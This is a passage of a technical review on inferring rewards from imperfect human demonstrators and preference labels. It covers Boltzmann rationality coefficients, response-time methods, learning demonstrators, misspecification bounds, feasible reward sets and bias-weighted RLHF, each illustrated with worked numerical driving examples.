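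Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that a choice can be quick and accurate even when the gap is small, for instance when one option obviously dominates the other. They reply that the noise in their model may take a different form for each pair of options. This explains the accuracy of such choices but not their speed. If nearly all impressions favour the better option and are large enough to produce fast choices, their average must also be large, and in the model that average equals the gap. A looser version of the model requires only that the sign of the average match the true preference. It can accommodate obvious dominance, but the sizes of the impressions no longer measure value.

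The third theorem also assumes that the noise has the same shape and spread in every problem, as it does under a single β. It gives exact predictions for choices that nobody has observed. Suppose a person chooses y over z 75% of the time and x over z 90% of the time. The observer calculates 1 / (2 × 0.75), which is two thirds, and finds the time by which two thirds of the choices of y over z were made. If five sixths of the choices of x over z were made by that same time, the predicted probability of choosing x over y is 0.9 × 5/6, or 75%. Without response times, this prediction would require knowing the exact form of the noise. Because the theorem assumes that difficulty does not change the noise, it is of little use for comparing an easy state with a hard one.

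### Response times in reward learning

Since 2024 several groups have added response times to preference learning, mainly so that they need less data. When one option is much better than the other, people almost always choose it, and their few mistakes provide little information about how much better it is. But how quickly they choose still varies with the size of the difference.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, quantify the saving under the drift-diffusion model with a known threshold of 1. Their variance formulas imply the following requirements for estimating one gap with a standard error of 10%, if the person answers the same question repeatedly:

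| Value gap | Better choices | Answers needed, choices only | Answers needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 238 | 131 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 1,126 | 34 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 20 |

(The formulas hold for large samples, so the smallest numbers are only rough.)

Their method first makes rough estimates of the reward and of the average response time for each question, then refits the reward with a formula designed so that small errors in those estimates nearly cancel. They tested it on a data set of about 500,000 generated images, where it recovered rewards more accurately than a method that used only choices. But an existing reward model supplied the true rewards, and the drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the times. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when the drift-diffusion model is correct, but not whether people behave as that model assumes.

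In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three data sets of choices and response times. They then used the fitted models to simulate answers to an algorithm's questions. The algorithm had limited total time to find each participant's favourite option. In all three data sets, it picked the wrong option less often when it used decision times. Failing to subtract the time for seeing and moving from response times made little difference, though finding a favourite does not require accurate ratios between gaps.

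These gains depend on a constant threshold. Sawarni and colleagues fix it at 1, or treat it as an unknown number common to all questions. Li and colleagues give each participant one threshold. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets it to ½ for everybody, and proves that a model which adapts to new people from examples cannot always learn their rewards from choices alone but can do so with response times. In each case the learner divides the average choice by the average time, which gives v/a, and this is proportional to the drift when the threshold is constant. In the example at the start of this section, v/a is 0.25 in the unhurried state and 2 in the hurried one, so the hurried decision would appear to matter eight times as much as the unhurried one, although it actually matters twice as much. Using choices alone, it would appear to matter half as much.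 Adding response times without letting the threshold vary can thus turn an underestimate into an overestimate by the same factor, which is four in this example.

The square-root formula given earlier avoids this by combining both quantities. Li and colleagues tested a version of it, which they credit to Xiang Chiong and colleagues, and found that it performed less consistently than their own method. But each simulated participant had a single threshold, so the test did not include the threshold differences that the formula corrects for. A weakness of the formula is that it uses the log-odds, which are hard to estimate when errors are rare. When almost every choice is correct, decision times have mean a/v and variance a/v³, so dividing the mean by the variance gives v² without counting errors. However, a few distracted responses would inflate the variance and make the estimated drift too small.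 Li and colleagues warn that response times from crowd workers may be unreliable because the workers' attention varies.

*ResponseRank* (2025) relies less on exact timing. It uses only the order of response times, and only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by a single annotator, so a habitually fast annotator does not appear to have stronger preferences than a slow one. For a driver, the groups could separate hurried from unhurried states. Response times would then show which reward gaps are larger within each group, but any comparison between the groups would have to rely on reward features they share.

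*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) aims to estimate the average drift of a group of people who disagree, where each person has their own drift. Suppose 70% of people slightly prefer y, with a drift of 0.5 towards it, and 30% strongly prefer x, with a drift of 2. With a threshold of 1, y wins 52% of the choices, although the average drift favours x by 0.25. Response times provide evidence of the stronger preference for x, because choices of x are typically faster. As in the single-person case, drifts must be comparable, so a given drift has to represent the same strength of preference for everyone.

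Evidence from actual human response times is still limited. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) applies its method to an experiment in which people chose between payments at different dates. Including response times gave accurate predictions and changed the estimates of economically relevant parameters. This effect would be expected if response times carry information about preferences, but also if some choices were slow because they were hard.

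### States that the demonstrator is still learning

A driver at an unfamiliar junction may err because they have not yet learned what each action leads to. The coefficient then depends on experience, which an observer can measure by counting visits. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model a demonstrator who estimates the value of every action in every state and follows the Boltzmann rule using those estimates. The estimates for a state may improve with each visit. They require the total error over the first N visits to a state to grow more slowly than N, for instance like √N, so that the average error per visit shrinks towards zero.

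Early choices in such a state reflect what the demonstrator believes at the time, and only later ones reflect the true gap. As an illustration, let β be 1 and the true gap 2, and let the demonstrator's estimate of the gap after n visits be 2n / (n + 10):

| Earlier visits | Demonstrator's estimate of the gap | Better choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 90 | 1.80 | 86% |
| 990 | 1.98 | 88% |

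An observer who pools the first 1,000 visits to the familiar state would infer a gap of about 1.9, close to the true gap of 2. A rare state, such as a skid on ice, might have a true gap of 4 but only ten visits. If the demonstrator learns at the same rate there, the pooled choices would imply a gap of about 1.0, even without sampling error. The observer would conclude that the skid matters about half as much as the familiar state, when it matters twice as much. Dropping the early visits would improve the estimate for the familiar state but not for the rare one, where all ten visits are early.

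The method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse pools all visits in this way. In each state it chooses the values for which the Boltzmann rule reproduces the observed frequencies. Since choices determine only differences, it also fixes the sum of the values in each state. With n states, m actions and M steps observed in total, they prove that with probability at least 1 − ε the error in any action's value after N visits to a state is at most

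(2 / κβ) · √[2 ln(2nmM/ε) / N] + (1/κ) · f(N)/N.

Here κ is the smallest action probability in either the observed frequencies or the demonstrator's eventual behaviour, and f(N) is the bound on the demonstrator's summed errors. The left-hand term accounts for the observer's sampling error, and the right-hand term accounts for the demonstrator's incomplete learning. Both terms shrink as the number of visits grows.

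The guarantee is weak for realistic amounts of data. Suppose there are ten states, each with two actions and 1,000 visits, that β = 1 and f(N) = √N, and that the demonstrator takes the rarer action a quarter of the time. At 95% confidence, the bound on the error is about 1.55, which is larger than the gap itself (1.10). The actual error would usually be far smaller, because the proof allows for the worst case.

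The bound on the total error also gives rarely visited states less weight. It weights each state's error by the square root of that state's share of the visits, so a state with 1% of the visits gets a weight of 0.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider this fair, since the observer has less data there. But when comparing a daily decision with a rare emergency, the total error can be small even if the error in the emergency, the state that matters most, is large. The total also leaves out the period before the demonstrator has tried every action in a state.

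Without the Boltzmann rule, even unlimited visits would not be enough to estimate the gap between action values. The proof uses a demonstrator who always takes the same action. This demonstrator loses nothing whether that action is worth 1 and the others 0, or all actions are worth the same. No method can tell the two cases apart, so any estimate of the gap stays wrong in at least one of them. Later visits reveal the size of the gap only if the demonstrator keeps making mistakes at a rate that depends on it.

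#### What improvement reveals

A demonstrator's behaviour while learning can help identify the reward. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who update their value estimates after each trajectory. In one test they built four rewards that all lead to the same Boltzmann behaviour once the demonstrator knows the environment. An observer therefore could not tell which reward was correct by watching a fully trained demonstrator, but could identify it with near certainty within 500 trajectories by watching one who was still learning, with a β of 5. Potential shaping leaves the final value gaps unchanged, but it changes the rewards a novice receives along the way and therefore how the novice's estimates develop.

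The observer has to know that the demonstrator is learning. In a 5 × 5 gridworld with 25 possible rewards, Giles and Chan had an observer treat a learner as fully trained. After 181 trajectories, the observer gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%. The earliest trajectories were the most misleading, and inference improved as the learner's behaviour settled. Giles and Chan see this as a reason for the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. The practice works for states that come up in rehearsal. An observer who modelled learning but got its details wrong still did well in most cases. The simulated demonstrators had the same β in every state, so the results do not show that an observer can use learning to tell a small gap from a hard state.

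An observer can infer somewhat more by combining visits with response times. If a driver's choices at one junction become both faster and more accurate over the months, the drift must have risen, because a higher threshold would have made them slower. As long as the stakes at the junction have not changed, the rise comes from k(s) or from the driver's better knowledge of what each action leads to. If the drift grows from 0.25 to 0.5, experience has doubled the readability of the evidence there, and the observer can correct for this when interpreting the driver's early choices at that junction. To compare the junction with the car park, the observer must still assume that practice brings k(s) to the same level in both.

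That assumption fails when a state stays difficult. If several cars always arrive at the roundabout at once, the evidence there remains hard to read however often the driver returns, and further visits do not correct the inferred gap.

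## Inferring rewards when the coefficient stays unknown

For many recordings, none of these remedies is available. A learner must then assume a value of β(s) to turn error rates into value gaps, and overestimating it usually does more harm than underestimating it.

### Guessing too high or too low

Suppose a demonstrator picks the better of two actions 8 times in 10. The true gap between the actions is 1, and the learner considers only two candidates, a gap of 1 and a gap of 0, which would make the actions equally good. For each candidate, the learner sums the log probabilities of the ten choices. A total closer to zero means a better fit.

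| Assumed β | Total for a gap of 1 | Total for a gap of 0 | Probability of a gap of 1, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −6.4 | −6.9 | 63% |
| 1 | −5.1 | −6.9 | 86% |
| 5 | −10.1 | −6.9 | 4% |

With β at 5, a gap of 1 would produce about one error in 150 choices, so two errors in ten seem to rule it out. With β at 0.2, the learner expects an error 45% of the time if either action is better by 1, so the ten choices only weakly favour the true gap. After 100 choices with the same proportion of errors, the odds on the true gap are about 250 to 1 with β at 0.2, while with β at 5 the learner is practically certain that the gap is 0.

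Ghosal and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to overconfidence. At β = 0 the learner's beliefs stay at the prior. As β grows, they concentrate on fewer rewards, and as β goes to infinity the learner excludes every reward under which any observed choice was a mistake. They also claim that if the demonstrator never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes. But their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. At every positive β, a reward gap of 2 fits flawless choices better than a gap of 1, so the claim holds for the order of the actions but not for the size of the gap.

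The low coefficient also looks good in the table because the list of candidates is short. If the learner adds a gap of 7 to the list, that candidate scores −5.0 with β at 0.2, and the learner prefers it to the true gap by about 4 to 1. With too low a coefficient, the learner overestimates the gap unless something else limits the gap's size.

In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, the list of candidate rewards imposed such a limit. Demonstrators moved through a 10 × 10 grid of tiles in four colours. The learner considered 1,000 candidate rewards, each made up of four numbers, one per colour, whose squares added up to 1. The policy it derived lost a lot of reward when demonstrators were much noisier than the learner assumed, but did about as well as one derived with the true β when they were more reliable than assumed.

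The inferred rewards were less accurate in the second case, even though the policy was good. Ghosal and colleagues say this is because adding a constant to every reward can leave behaviour unchanged. It may also be because a learner with a low β averages over many candidates, which shrinks the estimate towards zero. Uniform shrinkage would preserve the ratios between gaps, but their error measure does not distinguish it from errors that would change the ratios.

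They also tested seven people, who gave two kinds of feedback. In demonstrations, they steered through the grid at six steps a second, and their marker kept sliding when they didn't press a key. In comparisons, they chose between two finished routes with no time limit. Fitting β to the hurried demonstrations gave better results than setting it to 1 (p = 0.02). Fitting it to the comparisons, where people made few mistakes, made no clear difference (p = 0.34). Hurried and unhurried feedback had separate coefficients, but each applied to every state.

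*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports an August 2026 sensitivity test of four values of β, using 30 random seeds and 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed the demonstrator was less reliable than it really was. Overall, slightly underestimating reliability did less harm than overestimating it. The test compared how much probability the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action, so it does not show whether the learner got the sizes of the gaps right.

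Both papers vary only a single global coefficient, so their advice to guess low concerns the overall level of β. That level cancels when the learner compares two separately estimated gaps. The advice does not help a designer decide whether to lower β at the roundabout but not in the car park.

### Lowering the coefficient in one state

Lowering β(s) in a single state makes the choices there weaker evidence, so the prior counts for more. But it also makes the same log-odds imply a larger gap, because the learner divides them by a smaller number.

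Suppose the learner sees 40 choices at the roundabout, of which about 33 are correct (log-odds of 1.5). Its prior for the gap is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3. The true coefficient is 0.5 and the true gap is 3.

| Assumed β at the roundabout | Gap implied by the choices alone | Most probable gap, given the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.8 |
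| 0.1 | 15 | 6.1 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 150 | 1.1 |

As β falls to about 0.1, the increase in the implied gap has the stronger effect on the estimate. Below that, the learner assumes the choices are so noisy that its estimate moves back toward zero, the most probable gap under the prior. So if the designer sets β too low for a hard state, the learner will again infer that the state is unimportant, which is the error that lowering β should correct.

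A designer can make the choices from a hard state count for less by multiplying that state's log-likelihood by a weight below 1. This is no substitute for a lower coefficient, because it makes the estimate more uncertain without correcting it. With β at 1 and a weight of one quarter, the 40 choices count as 10, but they still imply a gap of 1.5, which is half the true gap.

Another option is to give β(s) its own prior. Suppose the logarithms of the gaps and of the coefficients follow bell curves with the same spread, independently in each state. With unlimited data, the learner then attributes half of any difference in log-odds, on a logarithmic scale, to the gaps and half to the coefficients. The driver's log-odds are 3 in the car park and 1.5 at the roundabout, so the learner estimates that the roundabout gap is 0.71 times the car park gap, rather than 0.5.

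If gaps and coefficients typically lie within a factor of 3 of their averages, this estimate has a typical error of a factor of 3 in either direction, which gives a range of 0.24 to 2.1. The true ratio of 3 lies somewhat outside that range. Since the data were already unlimited, only information about the coefficients or the gaps could narrow the range.

### Bounds on the error from a wrong model

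Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how much a wrong model of the demonstrator can distort the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, one divides the true probability of each action by the probability the model gives it, takes the logarithm, and averages over the demonstrator's actions. The divergence is zero if the model is exactly right.

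Their negative result covers any task with continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, they construct a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

The construction picks intervals around the observed angles and makes angles inside them far more probable under the true reward. The intervals are so narrow that the higher probabilities hardly change the divergence, but they contain every action in the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, because its quirks would have to match the data exactly.

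With only two actions there are no narrow intervals to exploit, but a small divergence can still correspond to a large difference in log-odds when choices are almost perfect. If the true accuracy is 99.9% and the model predicts 99.99%, the divergence is 0.0014, but the log-odds differ by 2.3.

The positive result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. As the reward parameters change in any direction, the log-probability of every action must curve downwards by at least some constant c > 0. Hong and colleagues then prove that

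expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where the average runs over the states that the demonstrator visits, in proportion to how often they occur. The bound follows from how quickly the fit worsens away from the best-fitting reward. The average divergence limits how much worse the true reward can fit than the best-fitting one. Curvature of at least c means that a reward at distance d from the best-fitting one fits worse by at least cd²/2, so a small loss of fit implies a small distance.

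The condition rules out some reasonable demonstrators. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is best if a reward parameter is low or high, but not in between. As the parameter grows, the probability of going up falls and then rises.

For the driver at the roundabout, a learner with β = 1 would predict 95% accuracy when the true accuracy is 82%, a divergence of 0.12. If the learner considers gaps from 0 to 3, c is 0.045 and the bound allows an error of 2.3. The actual error is 1.5, since the learner infers a gap of 1.5 instead of 3. If it considers gaps up to 10, choices near the top of that range are almost certain and the curvature there is close to zero. The bound then allows an error of 73, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

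Comparing states makes the condition harder to satisfy. If the car park and the roundabout have separate gaps, the log-probability of choices in the car park does not change with the roundabout gap, so no positive c exists. The argument still works if the designer averages the curvature over all observed choices, but c then shrinks as the rarer state's share of those choices shrinks. If 1% of the choices come from the roundabout and the learner assumes β = 1 in both states, the bound allows an error of about 27, even with candidate gaps limited to 3.

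Hong and colleagues found experimentally that the reward error fell as the learner's model of the demonstrator improved. Their simulated demonstrators misjudged what their actions would do, cared too little about the future or were still learning. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. As the learner's model moved from near-optimal play towards this policy, the learner estimated the landing site more accurately. In each experiment the learner inferred one number, such as the position of the landing pad or the reward at a goal, and none of the experiments isolated the effect of a coefficient that varies between states.

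### Keeping every reward that fits

A learner can also keep a feasible set, which contains every reward compatible with the observations and the stated assumptions, and rely only on what those rewards have in common instead of picking one. The two papers that put known limits on demonstrators' losses do this without assuming the Boltzmann rule, so their methods don't involve β.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, the optimal demonstrator reveals which action is best in each state. With two actions per state, every suboptimal demonstrator adds the constraint

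Σ (expected discounted number of errors in s) × Δ(s) ≤ largest permitted shortfall,

where the sum runs over all states. Only errors contribute, so a demonstrator who always acts like the optimal one rules out no rewards.

Suppose a trip includes one visit to the car park and one to the roundabout, with no discounting. The driver errs 4.7% and 18.2% of the time and loses at most 0.6 per trip. Then

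0.047 × Δ(car park) + 0.182 × Δ(roundabout) ≤ 0.6.

The roundabout gap is again at most 3.3, while the car park gap can reach about 12.7, because the driver makes few mistakes there.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, which needs no optimal demonstrator, a new demonstrator can never enlarge the set. The set is certain to shrink if the new person's permitted shortfall is smaller than the share of time they spend on new combinations of state and action, divided by the number of combinations already seen. With 50 combinations seen and 20% of the new person's time spent on others, the permitted shortfall must be below 0.004. (The paper scales each reward so that its values over all combinations add up to 1, which is why the threshold is so small.)

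The paper also compares this approach with a likelihood method that gives each demonstrator a separate β. It constructs data for which the feasible set comes arbitrarily close to rewards that make the best policy optimal, while the likelihood method's error does not shrink. This favors feasible sets when the shortfalls are known but the choice rule is not.

These constraints set an upper limit on each gap but no lower limit, which makes them weak for comparing rewards across states. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all gaps zero and always satisfies the constraints. The driver's set contains the true gaps of 1 and 3, but also gaps of 12 in the car park and 0.1 at the roundabout. The ratio of the gaps could be anything. If the observer knew that the car park gap was 1, the roundabout gap could be at most about 3.0, but it could still be zero.

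Exact losses would be much more informative than upper limits. Suppose the driver loses 0.595 per trip, and a second driver, who errs 26.9% of the time in the car park and 4.7% at the roundabout, loses 0.411. These losses give two equations in two unknowns, and the only solution is a gap of 1 in the car park and 3 at the roundabout. The calculation doesn't need the coefficient, but the exact losses, like the limits, must come from outside the data.

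A designer who accepts the Boltzmann rule can build a different feasible set by limiting how much the coefficient varies. If the coefficients of two states differ by at most a factor of k, the true ratio of their gaps lies within a factor of k of the apparent ratio. The roundabout gap appears to be 0.5 times the car park gap. With k = 1.5, the true ratio lies between 0.33 and 0.75, so the car park matters more. With k = 6, it lies between 0.08 and 3, so either state could matter more. The coefficients in the example differ by a factor of 6, so choosing k = 1.5 would have excluded the true ratio.

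Planning for the worst case protects only against possibilities the learner considers. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested a planner that maximised its average result over the worst tenth of the rewards it considered plausible. In 100 random grids, scored so that random behaviour got 0 and the best policy got 100, planning this way lowered the average score from 71 to 67. The score in the worst tenth of cases, judged by a more exact method of inference, hardly changed, from 49.0 to 49.7. The learner knew the demonstrator's β, so the rewards it considered plausible did not account for a wrong coefficient.

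### Lowering the coefficient for suspect choices

The method in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, from May 2026, adjusts the coefficient choice by choice instead of state by state. It applies to people who pick the better of two language-model answers. Another language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that a pick reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient for that pick is then

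β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. The designer tunes both on separate validation data. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, a pick with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

The score depends on which answer the person picked. Suppose a patient has heart failure, but the chart mentions asthma. A doctor who diagnoses asthma gets a low β, while one who diagnoses heart failure keeps a high β. Lowering β for the whole case would also give less weight to the correct diagnosis.

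The paper uses two question sets designed to provoke biases, one with 205 questions and the other with about 30,000. Each question has a correct answer and a biased one. The labels were simulated, and by default three quarters of them favored the biased answer. Models trained with the adjusted coefficients preferred biased answers significantly less often than models trained without them, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The method still worked when a large share of the labels was biased, and when the judge was imperfect.

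A simple calculation suggests why the judge need not be perfect. If labels favor the biased answer three to one and all have the same positive β, the learner infers that the biased answer is better, whatever the value of β. If correct picks have a β more than three times that of biased picks, the learner infers the opposite. The improvement therefore comes from the judge's opinion. People usually choose the worse option here, which the standing assumption about demonstrators excludes.

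The formula for the adjusted β is better understood as a way to weight labels, because the adjusted β does not estimate how reliable people are in a given state. For a reward difference of 1, the coefficients in the example give the correct pick a probability of 73% and the biased pick 50%. These probabilities add up to more than 100%, so they cannot both describe the same person facing the same question.

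Even as a weight, β behaves unevenly because it multiplies the reward difference. In ordinary training, each pick pushes up the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer with a force equal to β times the probability that the model gives to the opposite pick. When the difference is 0, the force is 0.5 for β = 1 and 0.1 for β = 0.2. When the difference is 4, the forces are 0.018 and 0.062, so the suspect pick (β = 0.2) pushes more than three times as hard as the trusted one (β = 1). Multiplying the log-likelihood by a weight would avoid this reversal.

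The tests also relied on questions with known answers. The designers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge's scores were backwards, and reversed those scores. A driver's trade-off between travel time and near misses has no known correct answer to check against, and a judge that mistook an unusual preference for a bias would remove that preference from the inferred reward.
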